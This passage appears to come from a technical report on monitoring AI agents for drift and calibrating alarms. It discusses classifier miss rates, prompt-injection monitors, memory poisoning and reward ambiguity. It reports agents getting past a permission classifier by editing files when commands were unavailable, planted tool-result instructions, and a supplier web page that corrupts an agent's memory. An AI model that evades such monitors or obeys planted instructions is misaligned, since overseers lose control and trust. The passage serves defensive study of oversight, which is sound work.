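Auto mode replaces a person who approves each action, so that person's error rate is the natural comparison. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid testers using the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

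The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Anthropic's data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not typical.

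The person who reviews an alarm can also miss drift. The rule of four cheap picks flags 94.5% of drifted batches, but if reviewers recognise only half of those as drift, the operator catches about 47% of drifted batches. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may become less attentive, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, although that study used prompts for ordinary commands rather than a queue of alarms.

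An independent test in April 2026 produced much worse results for auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for maintenance tasks in which the user's intention was clear but the permitted scope or risk level was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

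Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, gives the raw counts. Auto mode stopped 27 unauthorised actions and missed 115, of which 51 must have been file edits, which the classifier did not check. The classifier blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions it checked (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%). A block had a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so it gave almost no information about whether the user had authorised the action. Precision was still 55%, because 57% of the checked actions were unauthorised. This precision is three times the 17% calculated for ordinary work with one dangerous call in 1,000, although the same classifier discriminates far better there.

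False blocks also rose from 9% in low-risk settings to 35% in high-risk ones, according to the summary. The classifier may have responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had permitted it. Ji and colleagues do not see the 81% and 17% figures as contradictory, and attribute the gap to the difference in workload. The miss rate was 11% in the August study, which used clearly dangerous commands. Operators can therefore expect a published miss rate to hold only for cases like those tested.

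### The unit on which alarms are counted

An operator may pay for false alarms by the action, the session, the task or the agent, and a rate that looks low for one of these can be high for another. If each of n checks has a false-alarm probability of p and the checks are independent, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 200 checked calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block if the blocks are independent. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from 0.4%, if false blocks always happen together, to 80%, if they never do. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found a block in about 10% of its sessions. If all those blocks were false and independent, a typical session would have about 26 checked calls, but longer sessions could give the same figure if false blocks cluster.

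The purchasing monitor has a false-positive rate of 1.3% per batch, so an agent that completes one batch each working day has about a 24% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a month. An operator with 100 such agents would investigate about 24 of them every month even if none had drifted.

Gao tested how much the alarm unit matters for activation monitors. A false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. In the main experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-7B worked on AgentDojo tasks and received a tool result with a planted instruction. The monitors predicted from the model's next request whether it would carry out that instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and treated the case as the alarm unit, so an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. There were 75 cases with at least one safe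 attempt and 38 with at least one unsafe attempt.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and tool information | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Activations at the last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Both combined | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Activations averaged over the request | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

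The probe with the highest AUROC caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% budget, though its AUROC is for single attempts and the others are for whole cases. A strict threshold depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores. If those score above nearly all the unsafe cases, the monitor catches almost nothing, however well it ranks the rest. Running each case ten times makes this worse, because the highest of ten safe scores tends to be well above a typical one.

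Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases, so Gao classes the evidence as insufficient. Even so, catching none of 38 cases would be unlikely if the true detection rate were above about 8%. The text monitor did almost as badly at the 5% budget, so the problem is not limited to monitoring activations. The text monitor's result depended heavily on the unit counted. When Gao counted only the first attempt in each case, it caught 36% of the unsafe cases at that budget instead of 5%, though there were only 14 unsafe cases.

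Activation monitors did better on other tasks. Gao's monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined activations with text, had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of these requests at the 5% budget, compared with 38% for text alone. For predicting refusals, the combined monitor caught 72% and text alone caught 61%. In an exploratory analysis of the refusal data, Gao trained a monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught more refusals and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% budget made detection worse.

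An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. In the AgentDojo test at the 5% budget, all the correct alarms came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. A company that monitors many purchasing agents might find that most false alarms concern the agents that buy steel, because low-emission steel often runs out.

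### Certifying a threshold

An operator who sets a threshold from past scores needs enough cases without drift to know how high such scores can go. The strictest choice is to raise an alarm only above the highest score in m undrifted cases. This fails to keep the false-positive rate within a budget of α if all m scores happen to miss the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the operator needs

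m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% budget and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, so m must be at least 59. A 10% budget requires at least 29 cases and a 1% budget at least 299. With more cases, the operator can lower the threshold and catch more drift. Gao had 100 calibration cases for AgentDojo, enough to set the threshold at the second-highest score for the 5% budget and at the fifth-highest for the 10% budget.

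Gao's test with web-browsing agents included only 23 cases without failures. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but no threshold could meet either false-alarm budget with 95% confidence, so Gao's procedure never raised an alarm. The procedure's false-positive rate of zero therefore doesn't show that it was accurate.

The cases also have to be independent. If the alarm unit is one agent working for a month, the operator needs 59 months of verified work without drift, which would take one agent almost five years. Fifty-nine agents could do that much work in a month, but if they share a model, a prompt and a supplier catalogue, one misread price list could affect all of them at once. Independence matters for other counts too. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent in auto mode succeeded against any of three models. The attempts were ten repetitions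 of 72 scenarios, and zero successes in 72 independent scenarios would still be compatible with a success rate of about 4%. The test is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, since only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without it.

A certified threshold can still fail if live cases differ from the calibration cases. The AgentDojo thresholds for a 10% budget produced false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of test cases. Gao calculates that the activation monitor had only a 0.17% chance of a result this bad if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. More calibration cases of the same kind would not have prevented it. A model update can also make live cases differ from the calibration cases.

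### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold in a similar way but limits the false-alarm rate on average. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simple monitor. A separate verifier model gives each step of an output a score s for how safe it looks, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time s falls below a fixed threshold λ. Whether a run triggers an alarm therefore depends only on its lowest score.

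The operator collects n safe runs and calculates R(λ), the share of them that a given threshold would flag. To limit false alarms to a rate of ε, the operator chooses the largest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

If the threshold flags k of the n runs, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1). This is the chance that the next run is among the k + 1 lowest when all n + 1 runs are ranked by their lowest scores, provided the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The next run is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

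With 99 safe runs and a 5% limit, the operator can set the threshold so that it flags four of the runs. The false-alarm rate then averages 5% across all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. For any one set, the rate has about a 44% chance of exceeding 5% and a 5% chance of exceeding 9%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is within 5% can let the threshold flag only one of the 99 runs. At a 5% limit, the average guarantee needs at least 19 safe runs and the high-confidence guarantee needs at least 59. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the high-confidence guarantee when an error would have serious consequences and there are enough runs to calibrate it.

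The researchers tested both versions on solutions to math problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. An alarm counted as false if the final answer was correct. Both versions kept false alarms within their limits. E-valuator also did so with a calibrated threshold, but with a threshold of 1/α it exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The fixed threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while E-valuator caught more of them but much later.

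Calibration cannot make up for a poor score. With a verifier trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful texts in one set. With a general-purpose verifier, it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful cases in a set of conversations where people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong answers when it used the verifier, but only about half when it used the model's own token probabilities, which take no extra computation. Schirmer and colleagues used labels for wrong answers and harmful text, so these figures do not measure how well a score would reveal a change in values.

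The same method can limit misses instead. The operator takes unsafe runs and chooses the smallest λ that keeps the share of missed runs within the limit, with the same correction for sample size. The false-alarm rate then depends on the quality of the score. In the mathematics test, it was high when the researchers set a low limit on misses. The operator of a purchasing agent would also need at least 19 drifted runs for a 5% limit, and the guarantee would cover only drift similar to that in those runs.

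To limit false alarms, the purchasing operator could use one minus the filter's belief in drift as the score and treat a month's work as one run. The calibrated threshold would then limit the share of drift-free months with an alarm, even if the operator had guessed the hazard rate badly. This guarantee requires the months to be comparable, so a new supplier catalogue or a seasonal shortage of low-emission stock could break it.

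### Why alert counts give no miss rate

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system based on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads each conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. The system assigns a category and a severity, and passes suspicious cases to people. Over five months it covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest level.

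Those counts show that the reviewers' workload was manageable, at about 200 moderate alerts a month. They also show that the false-positive rate at that severity was less than 0.01%, since there cannot be more false alerts than alerts. Nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed, so the miss rate can't be bounded in the same way.

If 300 of the 1,000 alerts were real, the monitor could have missed no real cases, or it could have missed 2,700, a miss rate of 90%. The number of alerts would be the same either way. Similarly, the absence of alerts at the highest severity could mean that there were no such cases or that the monitor missed them. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure misses on real traffic with confidence.

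The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence that it misses few obvious cases. But even 20 independent reports without a miss would be compatible with a miss rate of 14%, and employees are more likely to notice conspicuous behaviour, which is probably also easier for a monitor to detect. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's reach, but that could still mean up to 10,000 runs in every ten million.

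Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would give an unbiased estimate of misses, but it is impractical when misconduct is rare. If one unflagged run in 100,000 contained serious misconduct, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

Planting known cases takes much less work. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement came from attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent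 would do unprompted. OpenAI's monitor caught every attempt when tested on agents that try to sabotage code, but according to Tarre, the company considers this test easier than real use in several respects.

The operator of the purchasing agents could use a misleading transcript to make a copy of an agent drift, then mix the copy's order records with the real ones. The operator could then count how many of the copy's records the monitor flags and how many of those the reviewers recognise as drift. To estimate a miss rate near 17% to within about five percentage points either way, the operator would need roughly 220 such records, about four times as many cases as Anthropic had.

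## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding

An alarm shows that a signal has moved away from its baseline, and a change in the agent's objective is one possible cause. The two-state filter gives an 82% probability of drift after three cheap picks in a row, but it would give the same figure if a broken emissions database had caused them. The operator needs to know the cause before choosing a response, because clearing the agent's context won't fix a broken database.

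### Telling the causes apart

Most of the tests below change only one thing and run on a copy of the agent, so they cause no real purchases.

| Possible cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The agent's objective | With its full context, working tools and correct figures, a copy still picks the cheap offer, but it rejects any offer that is both dearer and more polluting. |
| The agent's competence | The copy sometimes picks an offer that is both dearer and more polluting, or changes its answer when it gets the same order again. |
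| The tasks | The version of the agent from the trial period makes the same cheap picks on the new orders. |
| The user's wishes | The head of purchasing confirms the new priority through a channel that the agent cannot write to. |
| The tools | The emissions database returns wrong figures for products whose emissions are known, and the copy goes back to low-emission offers when it gets the right ones. |
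| Corrupted memory | The copy goes back to low-emission offers when the operator removes one stored entry, and nobody with authority wrote that entry. |
| A model update | The old and new models choose differently on the same orders, even with an empty context. |
| The monitor | The monitor's scores change on stored cases that have not changed. |

An alarm can have several causes at once, and one can lead to another. For example, a false entry in memory may have changed the agent's objective, so the operator has to establish both what changed and why.

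The operator can use logs to narrow the search for a cause before running any tests. Changepoint detection gives a range of orders in which the change probably began, and the operator can compare that range with the dates of model releases, catalogue changes and new memory entries.

Using detectors that respond to different faults also helps. Dubey's check on the form of tool results flagged some runs with corrupted context and 44% of those with injected loops, but none with any other injected failure, including goal drift. When this check raises an alarm, the tools are the first place to look. The judge model that caught every case of goal drift caught only 18% of corrupted context, while Dubey's CUSUM monitor caught all of it in the same collection of runs. An alarm from the CUSUM monitor but not the judge is therefore more likely to come from a corrupted tool result than from goal drift.

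### Checking the judge with anchor items

A judge model can change without notice when its provider updates it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates such changes from changes in the system under test by using anchor items, a fixed set of cases that people scored before monitoring began. The current judge rescores these cases at regular intervals. The system under test cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

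With all scores between 0 and 1, Li rescales the gap for each anchor as

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

and multiplies a running total by

1 + λ(q − g),

where q is the average of g before monitoring and λ is a bet whose size depends only on earlier results. If the judge becomes harsher, g tends to fall below q and the total grows. A second total with the opposite sign detects a more lenient judge. These totals are e-processes, so the operator can check them after every score. With five scoring criteria there are ten totals, and raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm at or below 10%.

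A separate monitor watches the system. The verdict is "judge" if the anchors raise an alarm before the system monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards (the guard window). The verdict is "system" if only the system monitor raises an alarm, or if the anchors raise one after the guard window.

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant responses from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries from TL;DR, both with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change at item 300. The system re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five items. Li compared the method with a rolling z-test at the 5% level, rerun on the latest anchor scores each time a new score arrives, which Li describes as the usual industry practice.

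| | HelpSteer2, anchor method | HelpSteer2, z-test | TL;DR, anchor method | TL;DR, z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on streams without drift | 3% | 75% | 3% | 67% |
| Detected a switch to a more lenient model | 97% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| Detected a stricter scoring prompt | 97% | 73% | 100% | 83% |
| Detected an artificial drop of 0.25 in scores | 97% | 73% | 100% | 83% |

The z-test's detection rates are little evidence that it detects changes well, because it raised an alarm on every stream with a change, and the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 10 of 60 TL;DR streams. The anchor method's 3% is two streams in 60, so the true rate could be as high as about 12%. The anchor method was also slow to detect subtle changes. When a more lenient model raised average scores by at most 0.07, the median delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR.

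A slow anchor check can lead to the wrong verdict. When Li used only 50 anchors and re-scored one every 20 items, the system monitor reacted to the artificial drop before the anchor check did. The method then wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 58 of 60 TL;DR streams. With the larger set of anchors, it made this error in no HelpSteer2 streams and five TL;DR streams. A longer guard window also helps, but the operator must wait longer before concluding that the system has changed.

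If the judge and the system both change, the method is designed to return the verdict "judge", so real drift can stay hidden until the operator recalibrates the judge. A verdict of "system" can mean any change that affects the agent's output, including new tasks and broken tools, not just a change in the agent's objective. To use the method, the purchasing agent's operator could have people classify 200 old order records as consistent or inconsistent with the emissions goal and add them to the records the judge regularly evaluates.

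### Rechecking a probe after a model update

An activation probe has a similar problem when the developer updates the model it reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied each probe, with its threshold unchanged, to a later version of the model. They ran 18 such tests on 16 updates of public models with up to nine billion parameters.

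The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than 90% in another. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, the largest AUROC change in any test. An update can move all the scores without changing their order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. For example, if benign scores follow a normal curve and all of them rise by one standard deviation, about 9% will exceed a threshold that only 1% exceeded before.

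When the false-positive rate fell, the probe also missed more attacks. It caught 74% of harmful prompts with the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 37% with the second. An operator who looked only at the number of alarms might think the probe had improved.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. An agent in use would rarely undergo that change. In the other nine tests, which mostly compared successive instruction-following versions, the rate doubled in two and fell sharply in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain why the first group had more increases.

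Shire and Kim propose scoring a stored set of trusted benign prompts with the updated model. Their check uses the mean and standard deviation of those scores to estimate the new false-positive rate, and flags the update if the rate has at least doubled or halved. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group, it flagged 91.8% of the damaging changes and cleared 89.8% of the rest. A check based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the damaging changes. Counting how many stored prompts score above the old threshold worked about as well as the estimate.

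If the rate has changed, the operator can choose a new threshold from the same stored prompts. Doing this with 1,000 prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to within about 2% of its target in the first group. A new threshold does not necessarily restore the old detection rate. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

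An update can change the probe's scores and the agent's priorities at the same time. If the agent has drifted and the operator resets the threshold using the updated agent's recent orders, the monitor will treat the drifted orders as normal. The operator should therefore reset the threshold using records that people have checked, and separately compare the old and new models' choices on the same orders.

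### A changed preference or a corrupted memory

Suppose the agent's memory now contains the sentence "cost comes first until the end of the quarter". The head of purchasing may have written it, perhaps with only one product in mind, or it may come from a supplier's web page. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies this problem in assistants that remember a user's preferences.

Two simple rules are to trust recent statements and to trust statements that arrive through the user's own channel. An attacker can time a planted claim to look like a genuine change of mind, and a user can paste a passage from a poisoned document into the conversation. For any rule that uses only timing and source, Hossain and colleagues prove that

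false acceptance rate + false rejection rate ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the total variation distance between genuine and planted changes in those two features, when the attacker imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero and the rule does no better than accepting claims at random.

CAPTURE also uses the interaction history. For each new claim, it can keep the old preference, replace it, add a new one, limit a preference to one context, quarantine the claim or ask the user. A quarantined claim can't affect the agent's answers and expires after about two weeks unless further evidence supports it. Asking is worthwhile when the burden of the question plus the chance of a wrong answer is lower than the error rate without asking.

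In 480 simulated test episodes, planted claims influenced CAPTURE's answers in 11.5% of attempts, compared with 20.0% for a filter that trusted only the user's channel. CAPTURE also followed 83.5% of genuine changes, while the filter followed 74.1%. But when attackers tailored their wording to the system, their success rate against CAPTURE rose to 24.7%, about the same as the 22.1% against the filter. An operator should therefore not rely on a classifier alone for an instruction that changes the agent's main goal. The operator can check the instruction with the head of purchasing in a minute, but the question should not pass through the agent.

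### Responses in order of cost

The least expensive response is to gather more evidence, though reading the logs takes some staff time. At the earlier figure of 0.25 units per drifted order, waiting for five more orders means a loss of 1.25 units if the agent has drifted, slightly more than the loss from a needless review.

The operator can learn more by presenting a choice where the rival objectives favour different offers. Ordinary orders are weak evidence partly because stock and delivery dates sometimes force a cheap pick. The operator can choose an order where both offers are available on time and the cheap one also has the lower total cost. Suppose an undrifted agent takes the cheap offer 2% of the time and a cost-minimiser takes it 88% of the time. A cheap pick then has a likelihood ratio of 44 instead of 6. If the probability of drift was 42%, a cheap pick raises it to 97%, and the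 other pick lowers it to 8%. On average, one such order gives about as much evidence of drift as four ordinary orders.

The choice given to the agent has to distinguish between the possible causes of the alarm. Offering an option that is both more expensive and more polluting distinguishes a broken agent from one pursuing a goal, because neither an agent that minimises cost nor one that cares about emissions would choose it. Including the correct emissions figures in the request distinguishes a changed goal from a faulty database. Swapping the order of the offers shows whether the agent simply takes the first one. Choices taken from real orders are better than invented ones. Some pairs of objectives may lead to the same decision on every choice the operator can offer.

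Restricting the agent's permissions limits the damage while the investigation continues. If every cheap pick needs approval, an agent that hasn't drifted sends about one order in ten to a person, and a cost-minimiser sends about six in ten. The operator could also stop the agent from saving anything it reads on the web. Pausing the agent prevents further bad orders but also stops the good ones, so the factory may run short of parts.

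A reset clears the agent's context and restores its memory from an earlier date. This can remove the cause of drift, but it can also remove authorised instructions that the agent still needs, which somebody then has to enter again. It also destroys the evidence unless the operator saves a copy first. If a model update caused the drift, a reset does not help, and the operator has to go back to the old version or build a new baseline.

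If the agent's next action might be irreversible, the operator should restrict or pause it before investigating.

### When an intervention does harm

Many systems correct the agent automatically without investigating the alarm first. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that this can do serious harm even when the alarms are accurate. They trained a small language model to predict during a run whether an agent would fail its task, and the model had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted risk passed a threshold, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

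On questions from HotpotQA, undoing actions reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. The same method left another agent, GLM-4.7, at 70%. The difference depends on how often an intervention rescues a failing run and how often it ruins a good one. If p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r is the share of those that it rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins, then

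change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

The gain is positive only if the failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. These values give a break-even failure rate of 82% and a predicted gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best method gained 2.8 points. The estimate of d is rough because very few pilot runs succeeded without help.

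Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor, intervening only in runs that would have failed, would add just four to eight points on HotpotQA, because agents seldom recovered. A third agent, Qwen-3-8B, had a success rate of 57% with no intervention, 51% when the trained model chose when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were as frequent but came at random steps. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already right. The researchers recommend measuring p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and not intervening before the third step.

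Dubey's repairs were more successful. When a check found an error in a completed run, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and told it which check had failed, but not the right answer. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a retry without that information, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. The checks flagged no correct runs, so the repairs could not ruin one. In a small separate test, retrying fixed four of five cases of goal drift, but retrying with a broken tool produced the same bad result.

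The purchasing operator can apply the same formula to flagged agents, taking p as the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a warning about the emissions goal corrects half of the drifted agents but makes one undrifted agent in ten refuse cheap offers even when nothing else is in stock. If both outcomes matter equally, the warning helps when more than 17% of alarms are real. Under the rule that flags four cheap picks in ten, 43% of alarms are real when 1% of batches come from a drifted agent, so the warning helps. If only 0.1% of batches do, the share falls to 7% and the warning does more harm than good. The 17% threshold would be lower if leaving a drifted agent uncorrected were much worse than disrupting an undrifted one.

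### One alarm from trigger to verdict

Suppose the agent makes cheap picks on orders 213, 214 and 215. At the third pick, the filter's probability of drift rises past 50% to 82%, and the operator holds order 216.

The stock records show that the low-emission offer for order 213 had sold out. Any agent would have picked the cheap one, so that pick has a likelihood ratio of 1. The agent had a free choice on the other two orders. If about 8% of orders leave no choice, the overall rates of 10% and 60% mean that an undrifted agent picks the cheap offer in 2% of free choices and a drifted one in about 56%. Each of the two free picks therefore has a likelihood ratio of 28. These corrections raise the probability of drift to 96%, even though one of the three picks no longer counts.

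That is strong evidence that the agent's choices have changed, but it does not identify the cause. The operator reruns the monitor on stored records and gets the same results as before. The model version and system prompt have not changed, and there is no authorised change on record. The trial version of the agent picks the low-emission offer on orders 214 and 215, so the tasks are not the cause. The emissions database returns correct figures for products the operator knows.

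The operator then tests a copy of the agent with its full context. On five orders where one offer is both more expensive and more polluting, the copy rejects that offer every time. An agent choosing at random would do this 3% of the time. The operator then gives the copy order 216, with the emissions figures in the request and both offers in stock. The copy picks the cheaper offer, and does so again when the operator swaps the offers' positions. A second copy with an empty context and no stored memory picks the low-emission offer both times, so the cause is probably something in the agent's context or memory.

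CAPTURE measures how much a stored memory matters by generating the answer again without it. The operator does this for each recent memory. Removing "cost comes first until the end of the quarter" makes the first copy choose the low-emission offer. According to the log, the agent saved that sentence from a supplier's web page just before order 213. The head of purchasing confirms by phone that she gave no such instruction, so the operator classifies the alarm as drift caused by a corrupted memory.

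The operator deletes the entry and restarts the agent with a clean context, because the old one contains cheap picks that the agent might imitate. Orders 214 and 215 go to a buyer for review, while order 213 stands. Cheap picks need approval for the next 20 orders, and the agent is no longer allowed to save instructions from web pages. If the head of purchasing had confirmed the instruction, all three picks would have been correct, and the operator would have changed the baseline and left the agent alone.

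## What proxy signals cannot establish

The operator in the last example could trace the false instruction because the two objectives favoured different offers on orders 214 and 215. Suppose instead that a new supplier is both the cheapest and the least polluting on every order. An agent that prefers low emissions picks this supplier 95% of the time, and so does an agent that minimises cost. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whether the agent picks the new supplier (95/95) or another one (5/5). If the operator gave drift a probability of 1% beforehand, it is still 1% after 10,000 orders.

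### When objectives agree

Alarm rules differ in how they handle orders that are equally likely under both objectives. CUSUM adds log 1 = 0 for each one, so its total doesn't change, and neither does the value of an e-process. The two-state filter, however, keeps adding the assumed chance that drift has begun. With a hazard rate of 1%, its estimated probability of drift rises from 0.8% to 50% after 69 such orders, and it raises an alarm without any evidence against the agent. Operators should therefore record how many recent orders could have distinguished the objectives, along with the monitor's output.

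Occasional conflicts between the objectives help to detect a switch, but detection is slow. If the objectives disagree on one order in 20, the CUSUM delay for a full switch to minimising cost grows from about 12 orders to about 245.

Agents that prefer the same offer can still differ in how often they make mistakes. Under the softmax choice model, an agent makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake for its goal. If the emissions agent picks the new supplier 97% of the time and the cost-minimiser 95%, CUSUM would need about 1,600 orders to detect the change. The result would depend entirely on that difference in error rates, which a slightly harder set of orders could also produce.

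The same problem arises in training. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on the oversight of autonomous systems, describes earlier experiments in which agents learned to navigate an environment. After the environment changed, the agents could still navigate but pursued something that had merely accompanied the reward during training. Tests in the original environment could not have revealed this, because the intended goal and the learned one led to the same behaviour there.

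To tell the objectives apart, the operator can create orders on which they lead to different choices. If both offers are available and the cheap one has the lower total cost, a cheap pick gives a likelihood ratio of 44, as in the investigation of an alarm. If the operator arranges one such order in every 20, CUSUM needs about three of them, or 60 orders in all. This only works for rival objectives that the operator has thought of. To detect that the agent has come to favour suppliers with short delivery times, for example, the operator needs orders on which the faster supplier has higher emissions.

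### Many rewards for the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal. Ng and Russell identified a key issue, degeneracy, in which many reward functions can explain the same policy. For example, a reward that gives every outcome the same value makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the agent does.

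More observations do not necessarily help. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out, no number of demonstrations can separate two rewards that produce exactly the same behaviour. They work out which changes to a reward leave behaviour unaffected. One is potential shaping, which turns a reward R into

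R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the situation before action a, s′ is the situation after it, γ is the discount rate (how much the agent values the next step relative to the current one), and Φ is any function of the situation. Over a long run the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting situation and not on anything the agent does.

Suppose Φ is the money left in the purchasing agent's budget. R′ then appears to penalise each purchase for using up money, but the penalties have the same discounted total whatever the agent buys, so an agent with reward R′ makes the same choices as one with reward R. An operator who compares inferred rewards from two periods could see a new concern for the budget when the agent has not changed. It is safer to compare the choices that the two inferred rewards predict.

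A reward can also shift between possible outcomes of the same action without affecting behaviour, provided the average stays the same. If an order may arrive early or late by chance, the agent behaves identically whether it values early arrival or dislikes late arrival by a corresponding amount. Skalse and colleagues proved that these two changes are the only sources of ambiguity for an agent that follows the softmax rule. The result assumes that the operator knows the policy in every situation, including those where cost and emissions conflict.

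Ambiguity is harmless if it does not affect the question the operator wants to answer. Let f(R) be the data that an agent with reward R would produce and g(R) the answer to the operator's question. The data are sufficient if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of possible rewards. An operator who wants to know whether the agent will keep choosing the new supplier on the same terms needs no further data, because both objectives give the same answer. If the question is what the agent will do when that supplier raises its price, the objectives give different answers and the existing orders are not enough.

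Observing an agent in different conditions can narrow down which rewards would explain its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed this for agents whose choices follow a rule like softmax. Their method requires observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments. The purchasing operator could compare orders across several product types, with different stock levels and delivery times.

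The operator must be able to assume that the reward stayed the same across those conditions, but an operator monitoring for drift cannot assume this. If the reward can change at every step, the ambiguity recurs at every step too. Shehab and colleagues prefer the explanation with the fewest switches. This is a reasonable assumption about the agent, but the operator cannot observe whether it holds. For example, an agent that changed its goal and then changed it back could look like one that never changed it.

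### Preferences or mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent pursues its reward in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the agent's policy π completely and looks for a planner and a reward such that p(R) = π.

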